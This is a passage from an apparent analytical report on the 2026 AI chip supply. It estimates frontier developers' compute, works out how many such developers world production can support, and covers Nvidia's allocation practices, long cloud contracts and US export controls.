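These totals include chips from earlier years, which C excludes. If OpenAI grows from 1.9 to about 5.5 gigawatts during 2026, it adds 3.6 gigawatts, enough for 1.8 million B300s at 2 kilowatts each. Those chips would cost about $77 billion, or $160 billion with servers, networks and buildings. They would provide 4.6 million H100e. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026, which would add 5 million H100e. C for the largest independent developer is therefore about 5 million H100e in 2026.

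The dollar figure is less certain because it depends on the type of chip. At the price Google pays, 4.6 million H100e of TPUs would cost only about $23 billion. Anthropic's bill covers a mixture of chips, since Forlini reports that the company runs its models on Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs.

Smaller developers have stayed near the frontier with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 600,000 to 700,000 H100e at the end of 2025, less than half of OpenAI's total. The leader therefore buys more than the minimum needed to build a frontier system, although nobody has measured that minimum.

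### The trillion-dollar cluster

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay forecast the size of the largest training cluster by assuming that training compute would keep growing about threefold a year.

| Year | H100e | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
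| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

The 2026 row was about right for the largest sites. Amazon's $35 billion site in Indiana has roughly 700,000 H100e, and xAI is aiming for 1.4 million at Colossus 2. Aschenbrenner also expected worldwide shipments of tens of millions of H100e in 2026, which agrees with the estimate of 30–35 million. His figure for total AI investment that year, about $500 billion, was too low by almost half.

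Training runs have grown more slowly than the sites. One million H100e running for three months in 16-bit arithmetic, at 40 percent utilisation, could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is more than thirty times the compute needed for most of the 2026 Claude models. Developers have used the large clusters for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users, as well as for final training runs.

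AI developers are already spending on the scale of the 2028 row, although not on a single cluster. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest frontier developers are planning infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. At the B300 prices above, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $45 billion, so the 12 gigawatts that OpenAI might have by the end of 2027 would cost about $540 billion.

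The trillion-dollar price of the 2030 cluster depends on chips continuing to improve. At $90,000 per B300, 100 million H100e would cost about $3.6 trillion in 2026. Aschenbrenner assumed that compute per dollar would improve by 35 percent a year, which would reduce the price to about $1.1 trillion after four years. At only 20 percent a year, the same cluster would cost $1.7 trillion.

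## How many frontier developers the supply could support

If frontier developers together get half of the AI chips made in 2026, about three of them could grow as fast as OpenAI. The same chips could carry out about 2,000 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The number of runs is so much larger because each run uses chips for only a few months, and a developer needs far more chips than a single run does, all year.

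### The division

The table applies N ≤ f × P / C to 2026. Production, P, is set at 32.5 million H100e or $400 billion, near the middle of the estimated ranges, and the share available to frontier developers, f, is assumed to be half.

A reasonable guess is that five large developers will get about half of the AI compute produced in 2026. Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would get about a third of the compute coming online that year. The other three (Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the former xAI) used about 3.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. If their compute grows 2.6-fold, in line with the world's, they will add about 5 million H100e, or 16 percent of production.

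| Measure of C | C | Available supply, f × P | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million H100e-hours ($140 million) | 142 billion H100e-hours | about 2,000 runs |
| Final run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.04 billion H100e-hours ($2.1 billion) | 142 billion H100e-hours | about 140 runs |
| Yearly compute bill (OpenAI, 2026) | $50 billion | $190 billion of rent | 3.8 developers |
| Hardware purchase cost, chips only | $85 billion | $200 billion | 2.4 developers |
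| The same hardware in H100e | 5 million H100e | 16 million H100e | 3.2 developers |

The first two rows assume 16-bit arithmetic, 40 percent utilisation and chips that run all year. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double the number of runs. Even if the next generation needed 10²⁸ FLOP per run, as the historical trend suggests, the supply would support 20 to 40 runs.

Developers do far fewer large training runs than this. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. Half of one year's chips could train 30 such models almost seventy times over. In a typical year since 2010, only three notable models used more than a tenth as much compute as the largest. Something other than chip time for final runs must limit the number of large runs.

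The result for the yearly bill is approximate. It prices the new chips at $1.35 per H100e-hour, the estimated rent for a B300, but OpenAI's $50 billion also pays for older chips and covers many of the new ones for only part of the year.

The last two rows describe the same hardware but differ because of chip prices. The $85 billion figure is based on OpenAI buying only B300s, at $17,000 per H100e, while the world average is about $12,000 because Google's TPUs are much cheaper. The H100e result is therefore more reliable. It ranges from 2.6 developers if f is 40 percent to 3.9 if f is 60 percent.

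### Why hardware is the better measure, and where it overstates the need

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs the equivalent of about 8,000 H100s for a year, but a company with only that many would have none left for experiments or serving customers. Rivals with chips for both would earn revenue from customers, which would help them buy more chips, while this company would have no such income. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

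However, the purchase cost in the table is OpenAI's, and a competitor may need much less. The number of developers changes a lot with other assumptions:

| What each developer adds in 2026 | H100e | Developers, if f is half |
|---|---|---|
| A newcomer's whole fleet, equal to OpenAI's at the end of 2026 | 7 million | 2.3 |
| As much as OpenAI adds | 5 million | 3.2 |
| Only the research and training half of OpenAI's additions | 2.5 million | 6.5 |
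| One site of the size planned for xAI's Colossus 2 | 1.4 million | 12 |

The third row would suit a developer that left inference to a cloud company, or one whose parent company was willing to pay for research without quick returns. The fourth is close to the scale of the smaller American frontier developers. Some companies operate with even less. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes the leading Chinese laboratories as globally competitive despite having fewer resources.

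Five large developers can exist, although the supply seems to allow only three, because the others are growing by less than OpenAI. OpenAI is adding about 5 million H100e in 2026. *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's data-centre capacity is due to grow from 1.4 to 5 gigawatts, which would add about 3.5–4 million H100e. With 5 million for the other three combined, the total is about 14 million, which fits within the 16 million available. The five could not all grow by as much as OpenAI, because that would take 25 million H100e, or more than three-quarters of world production.

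### How much compute each developer uses

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute the five developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned the chips.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100e | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figure for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
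| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its known data centres |

To get the intervals, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a plausible value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and reports the range containing the middle 90 percent of results. Some of the input ranges are guesses. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first.

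OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how many chips this could power by assuming that OpenAI's purchases each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, an early version of Blackwell, needs about 2,090 watts but provides 2.53 H100e. The estimated mix at the end of 2025 was about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells. That mix provides about 945 H100e per megawatt, or 1.8 million for 1.9 gigawatts. The full model also includes some older, less efficient chips and gives 1.74 million.

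The biggest uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by capacity. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the figure covers only computing equipment. If it also includes cooling and other building systems, OpenAI had a little over 1 million H100e. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill and typical rental prices is 1.64 million, which supports the higher estimate.

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. About half of the capacity was probably Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide roughly a quarter less compute per watt than the rest of Anthropic's fleet. Amazon's Indiana site alone had about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic, so a total above 1 million is plausible.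 But Anthropic's cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, while its power capacity was supposedly about 74 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips could explain part of this difference, and so could a lot of capacity arriving late in the year.

Google DeepMind is harder to estimate because it gets only part of Google's compute. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which about 69 percent were probably running. Its finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute goes to Google Cloud, which includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took up 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half:

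4.98 million × 0.69 × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million

The method for Meta is similar. The company owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which about three-quarters were running, and Epoch AI assigns roughly half of the running chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs. The rest mostly run the systems that select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. Rented chips add perhaps 90,000 H100e to the lab's total.

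SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its compute was at two well-documented sites in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, which together had about 550,000 H100e.

### Why the five probably used less than half

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. If chips took three months to install, 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and the five medians make up 38 percent of that. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the top of the range for their total is about 7.5 million, or 47 percent.

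If installation took half a year, only 12 million H100e were running worldwide. Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running, which would lower the five developers' total to about 5.6 million, or 47 percent. These figures leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which might equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Including them would raise the share to about half if installation was this slow, so the five developers' share was probably, though not certainly, less than half.

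Five hyperscalers own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, but much of it serves other companies or the hyperscalers' own older businesses. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest, but says likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies running freely downloadable models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. A frontier developer cannot simply take over these chips, because many are committed under long contracts.

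### An illustrative projection

The following projection is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the world stock starts at 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and triples every year, as it did in 2025. It also assumes that one leading developer starts with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e and quadruples its compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025.

| Million H100e | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
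|---|---|---|---|
| World stock at end of year | 60 | 180 | 540 |
| New supply | 40 | 120 | 360 |
| Leader's compute at end of year | 7.0 | 27.9 | 111.6 |
| Leader's additions | 5.2 | 20.9 | 83.7 |
| New supply divided by leader's additions | 7.6 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| The same, if f is half | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

World production grows ninefold between 2026 and 2028, but it supports fewer developers of the leader's size because the leader's compute grows faster. If the world stock grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's compute by a factor of b, the number of such developers the stock could support changes by a factor of a/b. Here a/b is 3/4, so the number falls by a quarter each year.

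The result depends heavily on the two growth rates. The next table repeats the calculation with other rates. It divides all of the new supply by the leader's additions, except in the last column.

| World growth | Leader's growth | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2028, if f is half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| 2.6 times | 3 times | 9.2 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 7.6 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
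| 2.6 times | 4 times | 6.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 4 times | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the leader would need slightly more chips in 2028 than the world makes, so it could not keep quadrupling. If the leader's chip needs grow only as fast as world production, the number of developers the supply could support does not change.

The share f can also rise. In the original projection, three developers of the leader's size would need 39 percent of new supply in 2026, 52 percent in 2027 and 70 percent in 2028. The number of frontier developers could therefore hold steady for a while if they took chips that would otherwise go to other users.

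The starting stock of 20 million is the number of chips sold, but the leader's 1.74 million is the number in use. Probably 16 million of the chips sold were running, and starting from that figure would lower every result for the original growth rates by a fifth. The leader's share of the stock rises from 9 percent to 15.5 percent by the end of 2027, at the lower end of the 15–20 percent that Dean forecast for each of the two or three largest developers.

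### The headroom argument

Frontier developers have been able to grow faster than chip production because they started with a small share of the world's compute. Josh You of Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026 that this compute headroom could run out within a few years. In his example, two developers together have 20 percent of world compute. They quadruple it each year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third each year:

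share after t years = 20 percent × (4/3)ᵗ

The share reaches about 40 percent after two and a half years and a little over 80 percent after five. You estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20 percent at the end of 2025, so the example roughly fits them. Four or five developers all growing this fast would use up the headroom sooner. The five largest started with about 38 percent and would reach 80 percent in about two and a half years.

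The share of new chips that the two developers need rises even faster than their share of the stock. In each year of the example, they need a share of new chips one and a half times as large as the share of the stock they held at the start of that year.

| Year | Share of stock at start | Share of new chips needed | Share of stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 40% | 36% |
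| 3 | 36% | 53% | 47% |
| 4 | 47% | 71% | 63% |
| 5 | 63% | 95% | 84% |

The supply of new chips would therefore become a serious constraint well before the two developers used all the world's compute. In the fourth year, everyone else would have to share the remaining 29 percent of new chips. In the sixth year, the two developers would need more chips than the world makes, and they could keep up the pace only by taking over chips already in use elsewhere.

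Once the headroom is gone, frontier developers as a group can grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips. For them to keep quadrupling each year, world chip production would have to quadruple each year too. If chip performance per dollar improved by 30 percent a year, spending on chips would have to triple annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029.

The more likely result is slower growth in compute, which would not stop AI progress. The stock would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, and developers could train new models with the compute they already had. Slower growth would also stop the decline in the number of frontier developers the supply could support, which is new supply divided by the leader's additions. Once the leader's stock grows only as fast as the world's, this number settles at one divided by the leader's share of the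 world's stock. If two leaders each had 40 percent, the number would be 2.5, and the remaining 20 percent of new supply would have to serve every other developer and every other use of AI.

### How the assumptions compare with 2026

World compute is growing more slowly than You assumed, at 2.6-fold a year according to Epoch AI, but the two leading developers' growth has not slowed. Their combined power capacity should rise 3.2-fold during 2026, from 3.3 gigawatts to about 10.5, if Anthropic reaches 5 gigawatts and OpenAI 5.5. OpenAI's compute has grown about a third faster than its power capacity because newer chips are more efficient, so the two companies' combined compute should grow about 4.2-fold.

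If the two leaders' stock of chips grows fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.6-fold, the leaders' share would rise from 20 to 40 percent in about 1.6 years, compared with 2.5 in You's example. After about 2.3 years, in spring 2028, they would have 53 percent of the stock and would need every new chip to keep growing at that rate.

Their plans for 2027 suggest a slowdown before then. Parekh gives 9.5 gigawatts for Anthropic at the end of 2027 and more than 15 a year later, while OpenAI might have 12 at the end of 2027. The two companies would roughly double their combined power capacity in 2027, which would multiply their compute by about 2.7. World compute has recently grown almost as fast, so their share of it would stay at about 30 percent, and they would need only about a third of new chips. For them to take 40 to 50 percent of new chips in 2027, as Patel forecasts, they would have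 to exceed those plans or the rest of the world would have to buy less.

Frontier developers' spending plans for compute have grown. In December 2025 Anthropic told investors that it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. By September 2026 it had signed agreements worth up to $517 billion for at least 14.8 gigawatts, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. The newer sum covers about a decade, so the two are not fully comparable. OpenAI, which plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, has raised its forecast of compute spending up to that year from $665 billion to about $750 billion.

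Demand gives both companies a reason to keep expanding. Bogaart and colleagues cite an estimate that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the number that the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold. Lenders are also preparing for more expansion. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe their $35 billion financing for Anthropic as the first deal on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for frontier developers through 2028.

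However, signed agreements do not guarantee working chips. Either side can cancel Anthropic's contract with SpaceX with 90 days' notice, and data centres may be late. In September, Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were behind schedule. A site of that size holds roughly 20,000 to 30,000 H100e, so OpenAI would need about 200 such sites to house the chips it is adding in 2026.

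## How scarce chips are divided among buyers

In August 2026 Nvidia's customers forecast enough orders to double its sales within a year, but the company expected to have enough parts to grow only about 70 percent. Colette Kress, its finance chief, told investors on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that supply would remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that by November Nvidia had raised its growth forecast to about 75 percent. If Nvidia cut every order by the same proportion, each buyer would get about 88 percent of what it wanted (1.75 / 2.00). But Nvidia doesn't have to share the shortage equally, and a buyer that orders early or has excellent credit can expect to get more.

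Higher prices could also close the gap, because some buyers would drop out. Nvidia plans to raise prices in early 2027, but the increases will not keep up with its costs. Memory has become so expensive that the company expects its gross margin to fall from 75 percent to 72 or 73 percent. A company that sold only to the highest bidders would be unlikely to accept lower margins during a shortage, so something besides price must help determine who gets the chips.

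### Early orders

Large buyers reserve chips long before factories make them. Nvidia already had purchase orders from every major hyperscaler and AI cloud when it began shipping Vera Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, in August 2026. That month, Amazon agreed to take 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by July 2028. Spread evenly, that is 1 million a year, or about an eighth of the number of GPUs Nvidia would make in 2026 if its estimated output were all B300s.

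A supplier usually wants a deposit before it sets aside production for one customer, but a buyer with a good credit rating can pay later instead. In the quarter to July 2026, the average time Nvidia waited for payment rose to 60 days because it gave some investment-grade customers (those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default) longer to pay for large purchases.

A newcomer without such a rating would probably have to pay in advance. If it ordered 1 million H100e of B300s for $17 billion and paid a year early with money borrowed at 10 percent, it would owe $1.7 billion in interest for that year. It would also need somewhere to put the chips, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in August that buyers often have to secure land, power and a building two or three years ahead. The trade site SiliconANGLE advised business customers to negotiate multiyear allocations for a specified quantity,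 with a fallback such as Blackwell chips if Rubin runs short. It considered a firm contract much more important than a small discount.

### Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers

Nvidia can promise chips years ahead because it has committed to buy its suppliers' output or pay for their capacity. These commitments reached $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. In October 2025 they were about $50 billion.

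Nvidia's revenue for the fiscal year to January 2027 should be about $420 billion, and growth of 75 percent would bring it to about $740 billion the year after. At a gross margin of 72 or 73 percent, the goods sold in that second year would cost Nvidia about $200 billion to produce. The $390 billion in commitments therefore equals almost two years of production at that rate. Kress said in August that the largest parts fall in the first three years, and Kerravala reports that the agreements extend to the end of the decade.

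Some of the money pays for new production lines. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes billion-dollar deals that reserve capacity for Nvidia through 2028 at six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. In November Nvidia announced a similar agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker. Kinsus plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5 times, with the addition due in the third quarter of 2028.

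These agreements help Nvidia and its customers compete for parts against other chip designers. They can also increase world output, because a binding commitment removes much of the risk that makes chipmakers slow to expand. Nvidia takes capacity from rival designers if it reserves existing production lines, but not if it pays for a line that nobody would otherwise have built.

The risk of overbuilding passes to Nvidia, which took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 when US export rules left it with inventory and purchase obligations for a chip it had designed for China. A new chip designer would have to accept similar risks before it had any sales. It would have to commit about $8 billion to reserve 2 percent as much supply as Nvidia on the same terms.

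### Long contracts for cloud capacity

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly reserve data-centre capacity instead of buying chips, and they too commit years ahead. Forlini reports that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus disclosed $542–567 billion in commitments for future compute and infrastructure. About $417 billion of that is for agreements that start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years. The rest is for capacity that becomes available between 2028 and 2031. The total is about twelve times Anthropic's annualised second-quarter 2026 revenue.

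OpenAI's existing and planned commitments include about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware. Nvidia expects to earn about $40 billion per gigawatt from Vera Rubin systems, so 12 gigawatts of them would bring it almost $500 billion.

A long contract helps the cloud company borrow, because lenders usually want a committed customer before they finance a data centre. The developer gets guaranteed access to chips and, if the contract fixes the price, protection from rising rents, but it has to keep paying even if its revenue is lower than expected. A newcomer would therefore need either enough revenue to convince lenders or a guarantor with good credit.

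Even the leading developers have trouble meeting that condition. Kress said they were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support, so Nvidia has supported them with its own money and credit. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier developers. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* describes up to $105 billion of credit support for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use. Nvidia is also backing nearly 2 gigawatts for another, unnamed developer. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, of which about $150 billion is outside the supply commitments.

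Nvidia expected developers with this kind of backing to provide about a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year, or roughly $180 billion by its forecasts at the time. The support lets more than one independent developer compete with companies as rich as Google. But a newcomer could count on this support only if Nvidia expected the newcomer to succeed, and the largest guarantee went to OpenAI, which already had more compute than any other independent developer.

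A competitor that rents out compute could also put its own needs first. Anthropic, which gets most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, has warned investors of this risk. It has started a programme called Anthropic Direct to reduce its dependence on these companies. Outside partners will provide the sites and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Anthropic expects to pay $125.2 billion over the five-year lease, before interest.

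### In-house chips

A company that designs its own chips does not have to wait for Nvidia. About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, while the other hyperscalers still depend mainly on Nvidia.

Savings from designing chips in-house can repay the design work quickly. If a design programme cost $2 billion (an invented figure) and each H100e then cost $10,000 less than Nvidia charges, roughly Google's saving, the programme would break even after 200,000 H100e. That is about a sixth of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Time and factory space are harder to obtain than money. An in-house chip needs the same scarce wafers, memory and packaging as Nvidia's, so a new design mostly changes who gets them and adds little to world output.

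In-house chips also tend to supplement Nvidia's instead of replacing them. Amazon ordered its 2 million GPUs while it was expanding Trainium. OpenAI has designed an inference chip called Jalapeño, which it claims is better than Blackwell, but it has committed to large Nvidia deployments through 2030. Huang argued that many custom chips suit only inference in one cloud or for one service, whereas customers can use Nvidia's for any stage of AI work in any cloud. He had an interest in saying so, but his customers' orders support his claim.

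A newcomer could instead rent or buy another company's in-house chips, as Anthropic does with TPUs and Trainium, but it would need software that runs on them. A developer whose software runs only on Nvidia chips cannot use spare TPUs when they become available. Anthropic has built a system that assigns work to different kinds of chips across several clouds, and told investors that this took years of significant investment.

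### Renting at short notice

Companies can rent chips that other companies have bought or reserved. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause of the 30 percent rise in GPU-hour prices in early 2026, when both were signing large new contracts.

When rents rise, most of the gain goes to whoever already has the chips. In the earlier example of a B300 that rents for $30,000 a year, the cloud company's costs are $24,000 and its margin is $6,000. If the rent rises by 30 percent and costs stay the same, the margin rises to $15,000, two and a half times as much. A cloud company that has already rented out all its chips at fixed prices gains nothing until those contracts end. Until then, its customers gain, because they pay less than a new customer would.

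In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the 300,000 H100e in Colossus 1, which SpaceX now owns, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. The rental costs up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. By October Anthropic and SpaceX had signed further deals that could bring the total to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini.

Anthropic got a large, working data centre without waiting for construction. SpaceX earned income from spare capacity while it expanded Colossus 2 for its own models. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium. If the whole sum was for Colossus 1, the price was $5.70 per H100e-hour. At that rate, a newcomer renting 1 million H100e would pay $50 billion a year, compared with about $18 billion at $2 an hour. It would also have to find an owner willing to rent out that many chips at once.

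### Owning, renting and using

Colossus 1 also shows why figures for chip ownership can mislead. After the deal, SpaceX owned as many chips as before and Anthropic still owned almost none. But Anthropic gained the use of compute equal to about a quarter of what it had used at the end of 2025, while SpaceX's own AI developers gave up nearly half of theirs. SpaceX also kept the long-term advantage of ownership, since it can cancel the contract and use the chips itself.

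A developer's models can run on chips that the developer neither owns nor rents. For example, when businesses use Anthropic's Claude models through a hyperscaler's cloud service, the hyperscaler supplies the chips and Anthropic receives part of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that counting these chips would raise Anthropic's compute by roughly 25 percent.

The table shows who owned the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The five US hyperscalers together owned more than 70 percent of it. Epoch AI gives figures for Google, Meta and China, and the other two rows are calculated by subtraction from the totals.

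| Owner | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | about 7 million | 35% |
| Chinese companies | about 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else, including SpaceX | about 5 million | 24% |

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, then assigns the chips to owners using the designers' disclosures, analysts' estimates, news of large purchases and its own study of big data centres. It counts chips from when the designer records the sale, even if they go to a server assembler first and reach the final owner weeks or months later.

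Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses "ownership" to mean control, without a strict legal test. Epoch AI may assign all the chips in a data centre to a technology company even if outside investors own part of the data centre. Chips that a developer rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the data.

The estimates come with 90 percent confidence intervals, such as 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e for Google's TPUs. Comparing two companies' intervals requires care because the same error can affect both. In a hypothetical example, Nvidia has sold 8 to 12 million H100e, with 20 to 22 percent going to company A and 17 to 19 percent to company B. A could then have 1.6 to 2.6 million and B 1.4 to 2.3 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more than B whatever Nvidia's true total is.

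### Nvidia's interest in having many customers

Hyperscalers are Nvidia's biggest customers, but they are also designing chips that compete with Nvidia's. If they bought nearly everything Nvidia made, they could demand lower prices or switch to their own chips once those were good enough. Nvidia therefore has reason to reserve some of its supply for others. In August it told investors that it saw a massive market beyond the hyperscalers, among customers with "no interest in designing their own custom silicon". Many of these are neoclouds, newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialise in renting out AI chips.

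The October 2026 figures come from secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's filing, and the July figures come from *Nvidia's segment split tells only half the AI demand story* (Chen, 2026). The 2025 figures are approximations based on yearly growth rates.

| Quarter | Sales to hyperscalers | Sales to AI clouds, industry and enterprise | Share of the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | $35 billion | $16 billion | 31% |
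| May–July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| August–October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

Sales to AI clouds, industry and enterprise rose 195 percent in a year, compared with about 71 percent for hyperscalers. The figure for these smaller buyers is slightly inflated because their purchases had dipped in late 2025, from about $17 billion the quarter before. In August Nvidia expected smaller buyers to provide most of the next quarter's growth in data-centre sales, but hyperscalers provided 61 percent of it.

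Nvidia seems to supply neoclouds before hyperscalers have all the chips they want. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* lists five cloud companies where the first Vera Rubin systems were running, including the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius along with Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

Nvidia also helps neoclouds serve smaller tenants. Lenders often expect a neocloud to rent a whole data centre to one customer for years, which leaves no room for anyone else. Nvidia now offers to pay for part of the capacity whether or not anybody uses it. Suppose a data centre could earn $1 billion a year and owes its lenders $600 million. If Nvidia guarantees $600 million, the lenders get their money even in a bad year, and the neocloud can take on many customers with shorter contracts. In return, Nvidia receives a share of the revenue above the guaranteed amount.

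Selling to more cloud companies does not necessarily give more AI developers access to chips. Nvidia said part of the neoclouds' growth came from hyperscalers renting extra capacity from them, and CoreWeave supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some of the $47.5 billion therefore paid for chips used by the same few companies that dominate the rest of the market.

Still, the pool of rentable chips is growing fast. Nvidia expected its neocloud partners to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. The added 5 gigawatts could power between an eighth and a quarter of the AI chips made in 2026. If a newcomer rented a tenth of that new capacity and filled it with B300s, it would have about 630,000 H100e, roughly what SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. But it would have to compete for that capacity with tenants that can sign larger and longer contracts.

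## How chip supply divides countries

A Chinese company cannot legally buy most of the world's AI chips at any price. The inequality N ≤ f × P / C assumes that all developers compete for the same supply, so a country with restricted access needs its own calculation. If each developer needs 5 million H100e and a country can obtain only 2 million, it cannot supply even one developer, however many chips the world produces.

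Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. The 5 percent given earlier for Chinese companies excludes smuggled chips. Including them would raise the figure to about 8 percent, based on Epoch AI's median estimate.

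### US export controls since October 2022

Earlier US rules covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies, including Huawei from 2019. Since October 2022, the rules have also covered advanced AI chips as a class. The main sources for this table are Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the latest rule.

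| Date | Change | Step it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Finished chips, chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Tighter and broader chip controls | Finished chips |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and on more foreign-made tools | Memory, chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with import caps for many countries (dropped in May) | Finished chips |
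| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China | Finished chips |
| July 2025 | End of the H20 restriction, after which China restricted H20 imports itself | Finished chips |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access, licences for five more countries, stricter checks by foundries and packagers | Use of chips in data centres, finished chips, processor wafers, packaging |

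The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have prevented companies in many countries from developing frontier AI unless they used American clouds. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that countries such as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia could each have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice that if they adopted US chip controls. Even the higher figure is less than a sixth of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five large developers, used at the end of 2025.

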